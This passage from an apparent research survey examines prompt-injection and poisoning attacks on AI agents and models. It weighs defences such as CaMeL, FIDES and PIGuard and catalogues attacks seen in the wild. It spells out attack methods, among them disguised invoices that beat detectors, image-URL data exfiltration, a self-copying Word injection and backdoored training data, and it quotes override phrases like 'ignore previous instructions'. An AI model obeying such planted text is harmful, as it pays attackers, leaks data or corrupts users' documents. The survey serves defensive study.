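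FIDES reduces this problem by hiding untrusted results. The main model receives a placeholder, such as a name for the text of the first email, and can pass it to a tool without reading the text. If it needs information about the text, it queries a quarantined model and restricts the form of the answer. For example, it can request a yes or no on whether an email proposes a meeting. The attacker then controls one bit, or $\log_2 n$ bits if the answer is one of $n$ options, which is too little to contain an instruction. But the attacker can still cause a wrong answer, and a false "yes" may put a fake meeting in the calendar.

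In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 genuine hijackings of an ordinary agent and none of FIDES with its rules switched on. However, they labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The result therefore shows that the rules work when the labels are right, but a company would have to label its fields correctly without a list of future attacks.

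The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding the data lets the agent complete many of the tasks that the rules alone would block, except in travel, where GPT-4o often mishandled the placeholders. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many of the banking tasks failed because the rules blocked them as intended. In a typical task, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions, but once it has read the file, it may no longer make payments. The same rule would stop the building firm's agent from paying any genuine invoice it had read.

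Neither CaMeL nor FIDES checks whether a text is true, so false content gets through both. For example, an instruction in an email can make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which FIDES will deliver with an accurate label marking it as untrusted. The label helps if a false value later goes into a payment, but not if a person reads the summary and believes it. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes such attacks from the system's aims.

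### Ten defences against the same attacker

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences with a more realistic attacker than Nasr and colleagues'. The attacker isn't told which defence is in place and receives only the success rate of each attempt. In each of six rounds, a language model reviews the earlier attempts, suggests why they failed and writes a new one. The table shows some of the results for agents running GPT-4o-mini.

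| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last four limit what the agent may do. Of these, Progent checks each tool call against a list of permissions for the task, DRIFT compares the agent's steps with a plan, and ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive value, such as an account number, came from untrusted text. ROPE gives the best balance on this benchmark, although four of the six people who created the benchmark also worked on ROPE.

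PIGuard failed when the attacker's text didn't read like an instruction. In one example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill. In the fixed attack, the bill contains a note addressed to the AI, and PIGuard deletes most of it. In the adapted version, the bill instead lists a small verification fee and states that the payee's account has changed. PIGuard deletes none of this, and the agent pays the attacker. PIGuard also deleted harmless text that agents needed, which is why agents completed so many fewer tasks with it.

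In CaMeL's worst result across the five models, attacks succeeded in seven of 389 cases (1.8%). All seven were in the travel tasks, where Costa and colleagues had found that some attacks counted as successes merely changed the text of an answer, so these may have produced false content rather than forbidden actions. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed much more than in its designers' own test, but the two tests used different models and tasks. Weak models writing bad programs can't fully explain the drop, because the share also fell from 89.5% to 38.6% with the more capable DeepSeek-v4-Flash.

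The trade-off is clearest for Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL reduced the number of cases in which the adaptive attack succeeded from seven to two, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 70.2% to 40.4%. Few companies would choose CaMeL on these figures, but six rounds is a small effort for an attacker. With longer training, Gray Swan's Shade succeeded far more often against Claude Opus 5. A guarantee is more useful to a company that expects attackers to put in that much work.

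Restrictions can also fail by preventing an agent from completing its tasks. On AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, Progent cut the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed from 46.7% to 6.7%. Ma, Li and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn because it would have needed many new rules. They cite an earlier test in which it stopped every attack but completed no tasks.

These designs are also hard to transfer to agents that type commands instead of calling a fixed set of tools. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's approach and Progent to such an agent and measured no clear gain in security with five models, whereas a defence inside the model did help. A command can combine several programs and files in one line, so outside code can't easily work out what it will do and where each part came from. *INFUSE* limits its conclusion to these adaptations.

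Researchers have attacked the restrictive designs much less than the detectors. Nasr and colleagues tested none of the restrictive designs. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that sells this kind of protection, tested Progent with one handwritten attack, which disguised the harmful action as a routine, pre-approved step. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the ordinary attack. They note that the disguise may have made the agent, a small open model, less likely to follow the instruction.

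### Protecting the training data

Cryptographic hashes and provenance records reveal changes to a file even if the attacker knows about them. But neither can show that the file was harmless to begin with, so an attacker can get past both by publishing a poisoned file before anyone computes its hash.

Filters and deduplication depend more on the attacker not knowing about them. Removing near-copies would have eliminated most of Graf and colleagues' poison, which used 40 repeated texts, but little of Hu and colleagues' poison, which used varied declarations. An attacker who knows about deduplication can therefore use a language model to vary the texts, for as little as the five dollars that Alber and colleagues spent.

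Developers can also look for poison later. Li and colleagues describe methods that reduce the influence of suspicious examples during training, and others that use a small set of clean data to find or remove a backdoor in the finished model. Some of these search for a small pattern that makes a classifier give the same answer to every image. A language model's trigger could be any phrase or circumstance, so there is far more to search. Nasr and colleagues note that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences against poisoning and backdoors.

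One method provably limits the effect of a planted document. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and chooses each answer by a vote among the models. A fixed rule, such as a hash of the document's text, decides which part each document goes to. A planted document reaches only one model, so it can change at most one vote.

Suppose that 51 models vote, with 40 for the right answer and 11 for the attacker's. Each poisoned document can at worst move one vote from the first group to the second, which narrows the gap by two. After $k$ documents the right answer still wins if

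$$40 - k > 11 + k, \quad\text{or}\quad k < 14.5.$$

Fourteen poisoned documents can narrow the vote to 26 to 25 at most, so they can't change the answer, whatever they contain and however much the attacker knows. Fifteen can reverse it to 25 to 26. In practice an attacker would probably need more than 15, because one document is seldom enough to change a model's answer.

The guarantee holds only if the parts of the training data are kept completely separate. If the developer removes near-copies across the whole collection before dividing it, one planted page could displace a genuine page in another part and so affect two models. The bound also applies to one answer at a time, so for a written reply the models would have to vote on every token.

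The main drawback of partitioning is that each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Guaranteeing an answer against 250 poisoned documents takes at least 501 models, even if they would all give the same answer without the poison. Splitting Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion training tokens among 501 models would leave each with about 12 billion, roughly the right amount for a model with 600 million parameters. Such a model would learn far less than Olmo 3, and a fact that appeared in only a few documents would be in the training data of too few models to win a vote. Differential privacy also makes rare facts hard to learn. Partitioning is much more practical for spam filters and other classifiers with only a few possible answers.

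### What an attacker gains by knowing the defence

| Defence | What knowledge allows | What remains protected |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ, SecAlign | Searching for wording that training missed | Little, against a determined attacker |
| Adversarial training for images | Better attacks within the limit, or visible changes outside it | A large share of images, for small changes |
| Detectors | Writing text that looks ordinary | Little, though they still stop careless attackers |
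| CaMeL, FIDES | Supplying false content, using side channels, tricking the user into approving | Actions that the rules forbid |
| Hashes | Planting the poison earlier | Files that were clean when hashed |
| Filters, deduplication | Writing fluent and varied poison | Little that experiments have measured |
| Voting on separate partitions | Aiming each document at a different model | Every answer with a wide enough margin |

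Adding layers of defence helps less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. Suppose a detector misses 10% of known attacks and the model follows 2% of them. If these failures were independent, only 0.2% of the attacks would get through. But an adaptive attacker searches for text that passes both layers and then reuses it. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, attacks continued to work when several detectors ran together. A rule in ordinary code that stops payments to new accounts is a more useful second layer, because rewording an invoice doesn't change whether the account is new.

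## What has been observed on the web and in products

The attackers in these tests were researchers, prize contestants, or programs working for them. Other teams have searched copies of the web and the emails that security companies filter for instructions that strangers planted for their own reasons. Most of what they found on the web was crude, and much of it came from website owners who want AI systems to leave their pages alone.

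### Instructions on web pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 release, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They found 27,860 matches, but more than half were harmless, often because the page was a tutorial or an article about prompt injection. The remaining 12,075 were real instructions, found on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

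The team then searched for the same phrases in Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, and found another 2,046 pages. The total of 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages includes these, but they don't help estimate how common such instructions are, because the team found them by searching for those phrases.

The instructions are concentrated on a few sites. The 9,676 pages came from 285 of the 24.8 million sites in the sample, since a site can send the same instruction with every page. In the combined collection, 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions.

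Site operators had written 81% of the instructions the survey found on Common Crawl pages. Another 18% were in material that contributors had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements. Fewer than 2% were in comments and other user posts, with 220 instructions on 127 pages. Common Crawl contains little social media, though, so it misses many of the places where a stranger could plant an instruction on someone else's page.

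The table shows what the instructions in the combined collection were for. Some had more than one purpose, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the system that reads the page | 8,894 | A request for random numbers |
| Protecting content or personal information | 4,093 | A ban on training on the text |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | A request to include a certain word in a form |
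| Unclear | 2,632 | An order to ignore earlier instructions |
| Promoting a product, person or source | 1,521 | A request for positive reviews only |
| Stealing data | 13 | A request for the system prompt |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive and the next two purposes as defensive, but a site owner who asks visiting AI systems for random numbers may only want to spoil the results for companies that copy the site. Site owners usually turn crawlers away with a file called robots.txt, but AI systems don't always follow it. Clearly criminal purposes were rare. Besides the 13 attempts to steal data, 157 instructions contained commands such as one to delete a database.

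Just over half of the instructions were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends before a page and browsers don't display. About 70% were outside the displayed page, in headers, code comments, metadata or data meant for search engines. Many of these would never reach a model, because extraction programs usually discard headers and often discard comments, as Saxton's did.

The team opened the remaining pages in a browser in January 2026. Where the instruction was still there, the page's styling hid it in 2,703 cases and left it visible in 236. Among the Common Crawl pages that the Internet Archive had copied a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction.

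### How often models follow them

Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 different instructions at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages they came from. Each model received each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs (1.6%).

| What the model received | Followed the instruction | Failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
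| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The small models did worst, following 8.0% of the instructions in plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. The paper's explanation for the lower rate in HTML is that HTML contains evidence that a sentence is hidden, while in plain text the sentence looks like the rest of the page. Many of the longer inputs also didn't fit in a model's context window, and these failed runs counted as not following the instruction. They account for little of the difference between HTML and plain text, since excluding them would raise the HTML rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4%.

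The plain-text rate may also be too low. Converting a page to plain text normally removes its headers and comments, so the model may never have received the instruction in some of those runs. In six runs, the model identified the injection but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

These figures suggest that an agent reading random web pages would rarely follow the kind of instructions the survey could find. At 1,000 pages a day, it would come across a page containing one about every four months and, at the plain-text rate of 3.9%, follow one roughly every nine years. The risk could be higher in practice because agents read the pages a search returns, and an attacker can work on getting a page to the top of the results.

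### Two other searches of the web

In April 2026, Google published *AI threats in the wild*, a study of Common Crawl. Google searched for stock phrases used in prompt injection, used its Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage belonged on the page, and then had people check the results. It found pranks, advice on how AI should summarize a page, and attempts to promote businesses or keep AI agents away. One page tried to send AI visitors to another page that never finishes loading. The few attempts to steal data or delete files looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google saw little sign of the more advanced methods that researchers had published.

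The study's best-known result is a 32% rise in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the underlying counts, so the rise could have been from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. If malicious instructions are as concentrated as those in the other survey, a handful of sites could have caused the whole increase.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a report published the same week by the security company Forcepoint, describes ten live web pages that the company's monitoring had flagged. One contained instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, and another contained a command to delete what appears to be a backup folder. Ten selected examples show that such pages exist, but not how common they are.

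Sewani regards the ten pages as evidence that attackers are using the technique, but several look more like jokes or puzzles. One contains an instruction to write a poem about corn, and another an instruction to repeat the word "cows". The page written to obtain an API key also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest. Sewani considers the page whose hidden text is labelled "AI funnies" the most technically sophisticated of the ten, and takes the label for a disguise.

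The collections probably overlap. One page in Sewani's collection has instructions for assistants to send users to its own site and ends with the words "Stop here". Khodayari and colleagues found a template with the same ending 1,262 times, all on one site.

According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Sewani does suspect organised tools, because the same wording appears on several sites. But site owners can copy a ready-made line from a blog post, and the larger survey found a lot of repeated wording but no sign of coordination.

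All three searches looked for phrases that people already associate with prompt injection, so they can miss attacks worded differently. An invoice stating that a supplier's bank details have changed, for example, would match none of those phrases. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions tried to replace the model's task directly, but this is partly because they searched for phrases that do so. In the tests of defences, many of the most successful attacks read like ordinary workplace notes, so the searches are best at finding the kind of attack that models resist most easily.

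### Web pages set up for fraud

In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found two campaigns with a more clearly criminal purpose. In both, the attackers manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find their pages.

One page imitated the documentation for Python software. It told AI coding agents that they needed to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, then explained how to pay the attackers in cryptocurrency. The other page imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included hidden text telling agents to treat the page as the authoritative site.

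Zscaler tested these pages on its own agent, using 26 models. Four of them made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the fake DeBank site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one, but no model was fooled when it could compare the two. Zscaler sells protection against such attacks, and its test shows that the pages could work on some agents, not that they had earned anyone money.

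A $3 fee may be small enough to avoid scrutiny. A company that requires approval for payments above $50 would let it through, and an agent's owner might never look into it.

### Demonstrations in which data leaked

A check on outgoing data can detect an attack on a product only if the attack sends data out of the organisation. The best-known attack of this kind is EchoLeak, which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw, which became public in June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711. The blog Hive Security rates its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and describes it as the first "zero-click" prompt injection demonstrated in a production AI system. "Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to open the attacker's email or click on anything.

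The attacker sent an email with instructions worded as if for its human recipient. When the user later asked Copilot about a related subject, the retrieval software put the email in the context window along with confidential material. Copilot's answer included an image whose web address contained some of that material, and the user's browser sent the address out when it tried to load the image. The request went through a Microsoft service that the browser already trusted, so a filter that checked only the destinations of outgoing requests would probably have allowed the leak.

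Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers before the researchers published their findings, and said no customers had been affected. EchoLeak is strong evidence that a widely used product could leak data this way, but no one is known to have used it to steal data.

In August 2025, the security company Zenity Labs demonstrated a similar attack on ChatGPT's Connectors, which link the chatbot to services such as Google Drive. According to *Hidden instructions in the document* (2026), the attack's instructions were written in a document in white text one pixel high. They made ChatGPT search the user's files for secret keys and send them out, again in the address of an image.

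### A report with the wrong figures

Another attack on a Microsoft assistant changed a document without sending data anywhere. Måløy (2026), in *Context Collapse, Part 3*, demonstrated it on 28 July with Copilot in Word. *Hidden instructions in the document* describes how it worked:

1. The attacker sends the victim a Word file containing instructions in small white text, and the victim saves it to OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage.
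2. The victim asks Copilot to write a quarterly financial report, without attaching or mentioning the file.
3. Copilot searches OneDrive and finds the file. The software removes colours and font sizes before passing the text to the model, so the instructions look like any other text.
4. Copilot writes the report with the financial figures halved, and adds the instructions to the end of it in small white text.

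The new report comes from a colleague, so other people have little reason to distrust it. When Copilot used it as a source for another document, the instructions worked again, even though the attacker's original file was no longer there. Måløy therefore calls the attack a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself. The demonstration covered two steps of copying, and no one had reported the attack being used on real victims.

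A leak detector would not catch this attack, because the report has the same author, label and recipients as a correct one, and a halved revenue figure is no more confidential than the true figure. Someone who noticed the error might blame a typo or the model's usual unreliability, so it is hard to know whether such an attack has happened outside a demonstration.

Måløy told Microsoft about the problem on 6 March and twice agreed to extend the usual 90-day wait before publishing. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour and introduced two fixes. The second moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5, on 14 July. Måløy reports reproducing the attack against GPT-5.6 the next day. Microsoft said it had addressed the findings, but The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* reported that the attack still worked.

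Both statements could be accurate. After each fix, the old wording stopped working and Måløy found new wording that worked, much as adaptive attackers did in the tests of published defences. Nobody else can check the latest wording, because Måløy has kept it private. The finding doesn't seem to have a CVE number, so anyone counting incidents from the public list would miss it.

*Hidden instructions in the document* points out that Microsoft's guidance for software architects tells them to assume that indirect prompt injection will happen. The company's product information for Copilot users asks them to review answers for mistakes, but its list of limitations doesn't mention that a document may contain instructions for the assistant. Someone checking an answer about a financial report for mistakes would compare the figures with the accounts, but might never look for white text at the end of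 the report.

### Emails written for a person and a machine

Criminals send emails with hidden instructions. Most of those that the email security company Sublime Security had seen by June 2026 were aimed at security software, according to its researchers Scholten and Filar (2026) in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*. The hidden text is meant to make an AI filter treat the message as harmless. For example, SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 with hidden remarks in several languages, probably to confuse the scanner, and an instruction to classify the email as "benign". If the instruction works, it changes only the filter's decision, and the victim receives an ordinary fraudulent email.

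By October 2026, some phishing emails targeted the recipient's AI assistant as well as the recipient. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed. The emails carried a password-protected attachment for the person to open and hidden text that could make an AI assistant describe the email as urgent. Barracuda also described an invoice with hidden instructions for the assistant to include in its summary a false task to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

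*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026), published by Sublime Security on 26 October, gives a more detailed case, based on emails the company had observed four days earlier. The emails went mainly to financial controllers and appeared to come from a founder or chief executive of the recipient's company. They included an invoice for about $88,000, an invented earlier conversation and a 10% discount that was about to expire. A hidden line, written in invisible tag characters inside an element with no height or width, contained an instruction for any AI agent to forward the email and its attachment to an address at the recipient's company.

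The attackers apparently hoped that the forwarded invoice would reach the accounts department, where a request from the financial controller's mailbox would look more convincing than one from a stranger. The building firm's invoice in the earlier example had the same purpose, but this attack only needed an agent that could forward mail, not one that could make payments. Since the message would have stayed inside the company and contained nothing confidential, nothing about it should have triggered leak protection.

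When Sublime tested several models on the email, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some recognised the attack and recommended reporting the message. These tests don't show how often a real agent would have forwarded the invoice. Trent doesn't mention any company that lost money.

The lack of known victims is weak evidence in either direction. Email security companies mainly learn about the messages they detect, and a company that pays a false invoice may never find out whether an employee or an assistant passed it on. The companies reporting these emails also sell the filters that stop them, so they have a reason to publicise alarming examples, although that doesn't mean the emails are invented.

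Counting hidden characters would also be misleading, because they are not always used to instruct AI. Microsoft (2026) found the same invisible tag characters in a large phishing campaign, where the senders had inserted them into words such as "funding" so that filters would not recognise the words.

### Job applications, peer review and a court filing

In other cases, people hide text to influence how they are judged. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 instructions on the web that promoted a job candidate, and Barracuda described a CV containing an instruction for an AI screening tool to give the candidate ten out of ten. The employer may not notice, since the candidate simply appears near the top of the list.

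Researchers have hidden instructions for AI models in scientific papers. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding them in 17 preprints (papers posted online before formal publication) whose lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions were in white or tiny text and asked for things like a positive review with no mention of weaknesses. A co-author of one of the papers, at the Korean university KAIST, called this inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn from a conference.

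A professor at Waseda University defended the practice as a way to catch reviewers who use AI when they aren't supposed to. That defence would be stronger if the text had asked for something recognisable and neutral, such as an unusual word, because asking for praise rewards the author whenever the reviewer breaks the rules. It's hard to tell whether such an instruction ever worked, since a paper with a good review might have received one anyway.

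White-on-white text has since turned up in a US court filing, according to *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026). Website owners once used the same trick to influence search engines. Hidden instructions in a filing could affect how an assistant summarises the case for a clerk or an opposing lawyer. Blocking messages from strangers would not help, because the recipient expects the filing and has to read it, as with the CVs and the papers.

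### Poisoned models in use

People have tried to poison deployed systems that learn from their users. In 2018, Google's Elie Bursztein described at least four large attempts by spammers over a few months to mislead Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay from Twitter within a day of launch, after users got it to post racist messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack. Some of the messages came from a feature that made Tay repeat whatever a user typed, so it's uncertain how much of the behaviour it had learned.

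The evidence for large language models is less complete. Carlini and colleagues looked for poisoned image data, and DFRLab investigated the Pravda network's articles, but neither confirmed that text planted by an attacker had changed a commercial language model.

To confirm that planted text changed a model's behavior through training, investigators would have to find the text in the training data and show that the model behaves as the attacker wanted even without searching the web. They would also need to rule out other causes, ideally by training a comparable model without the text. Outsiders can usually only test the model's behavior, because most developers keep their training data private. The developer could do all three but might not want to publish the result.

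A backdoor could also go unnoticed in a deployed model, since standard tests missed the one that Hu and colleagues planted. A user who triggered it by chance might mistake the attacker's command for an ordinary error. Investigators would have a much better chance of tracing a backdoor in Olmo 3, because its developers published the training data and code. They could search the data for suspicious text, then train smaller models with and without that text to see whether it made a difference.
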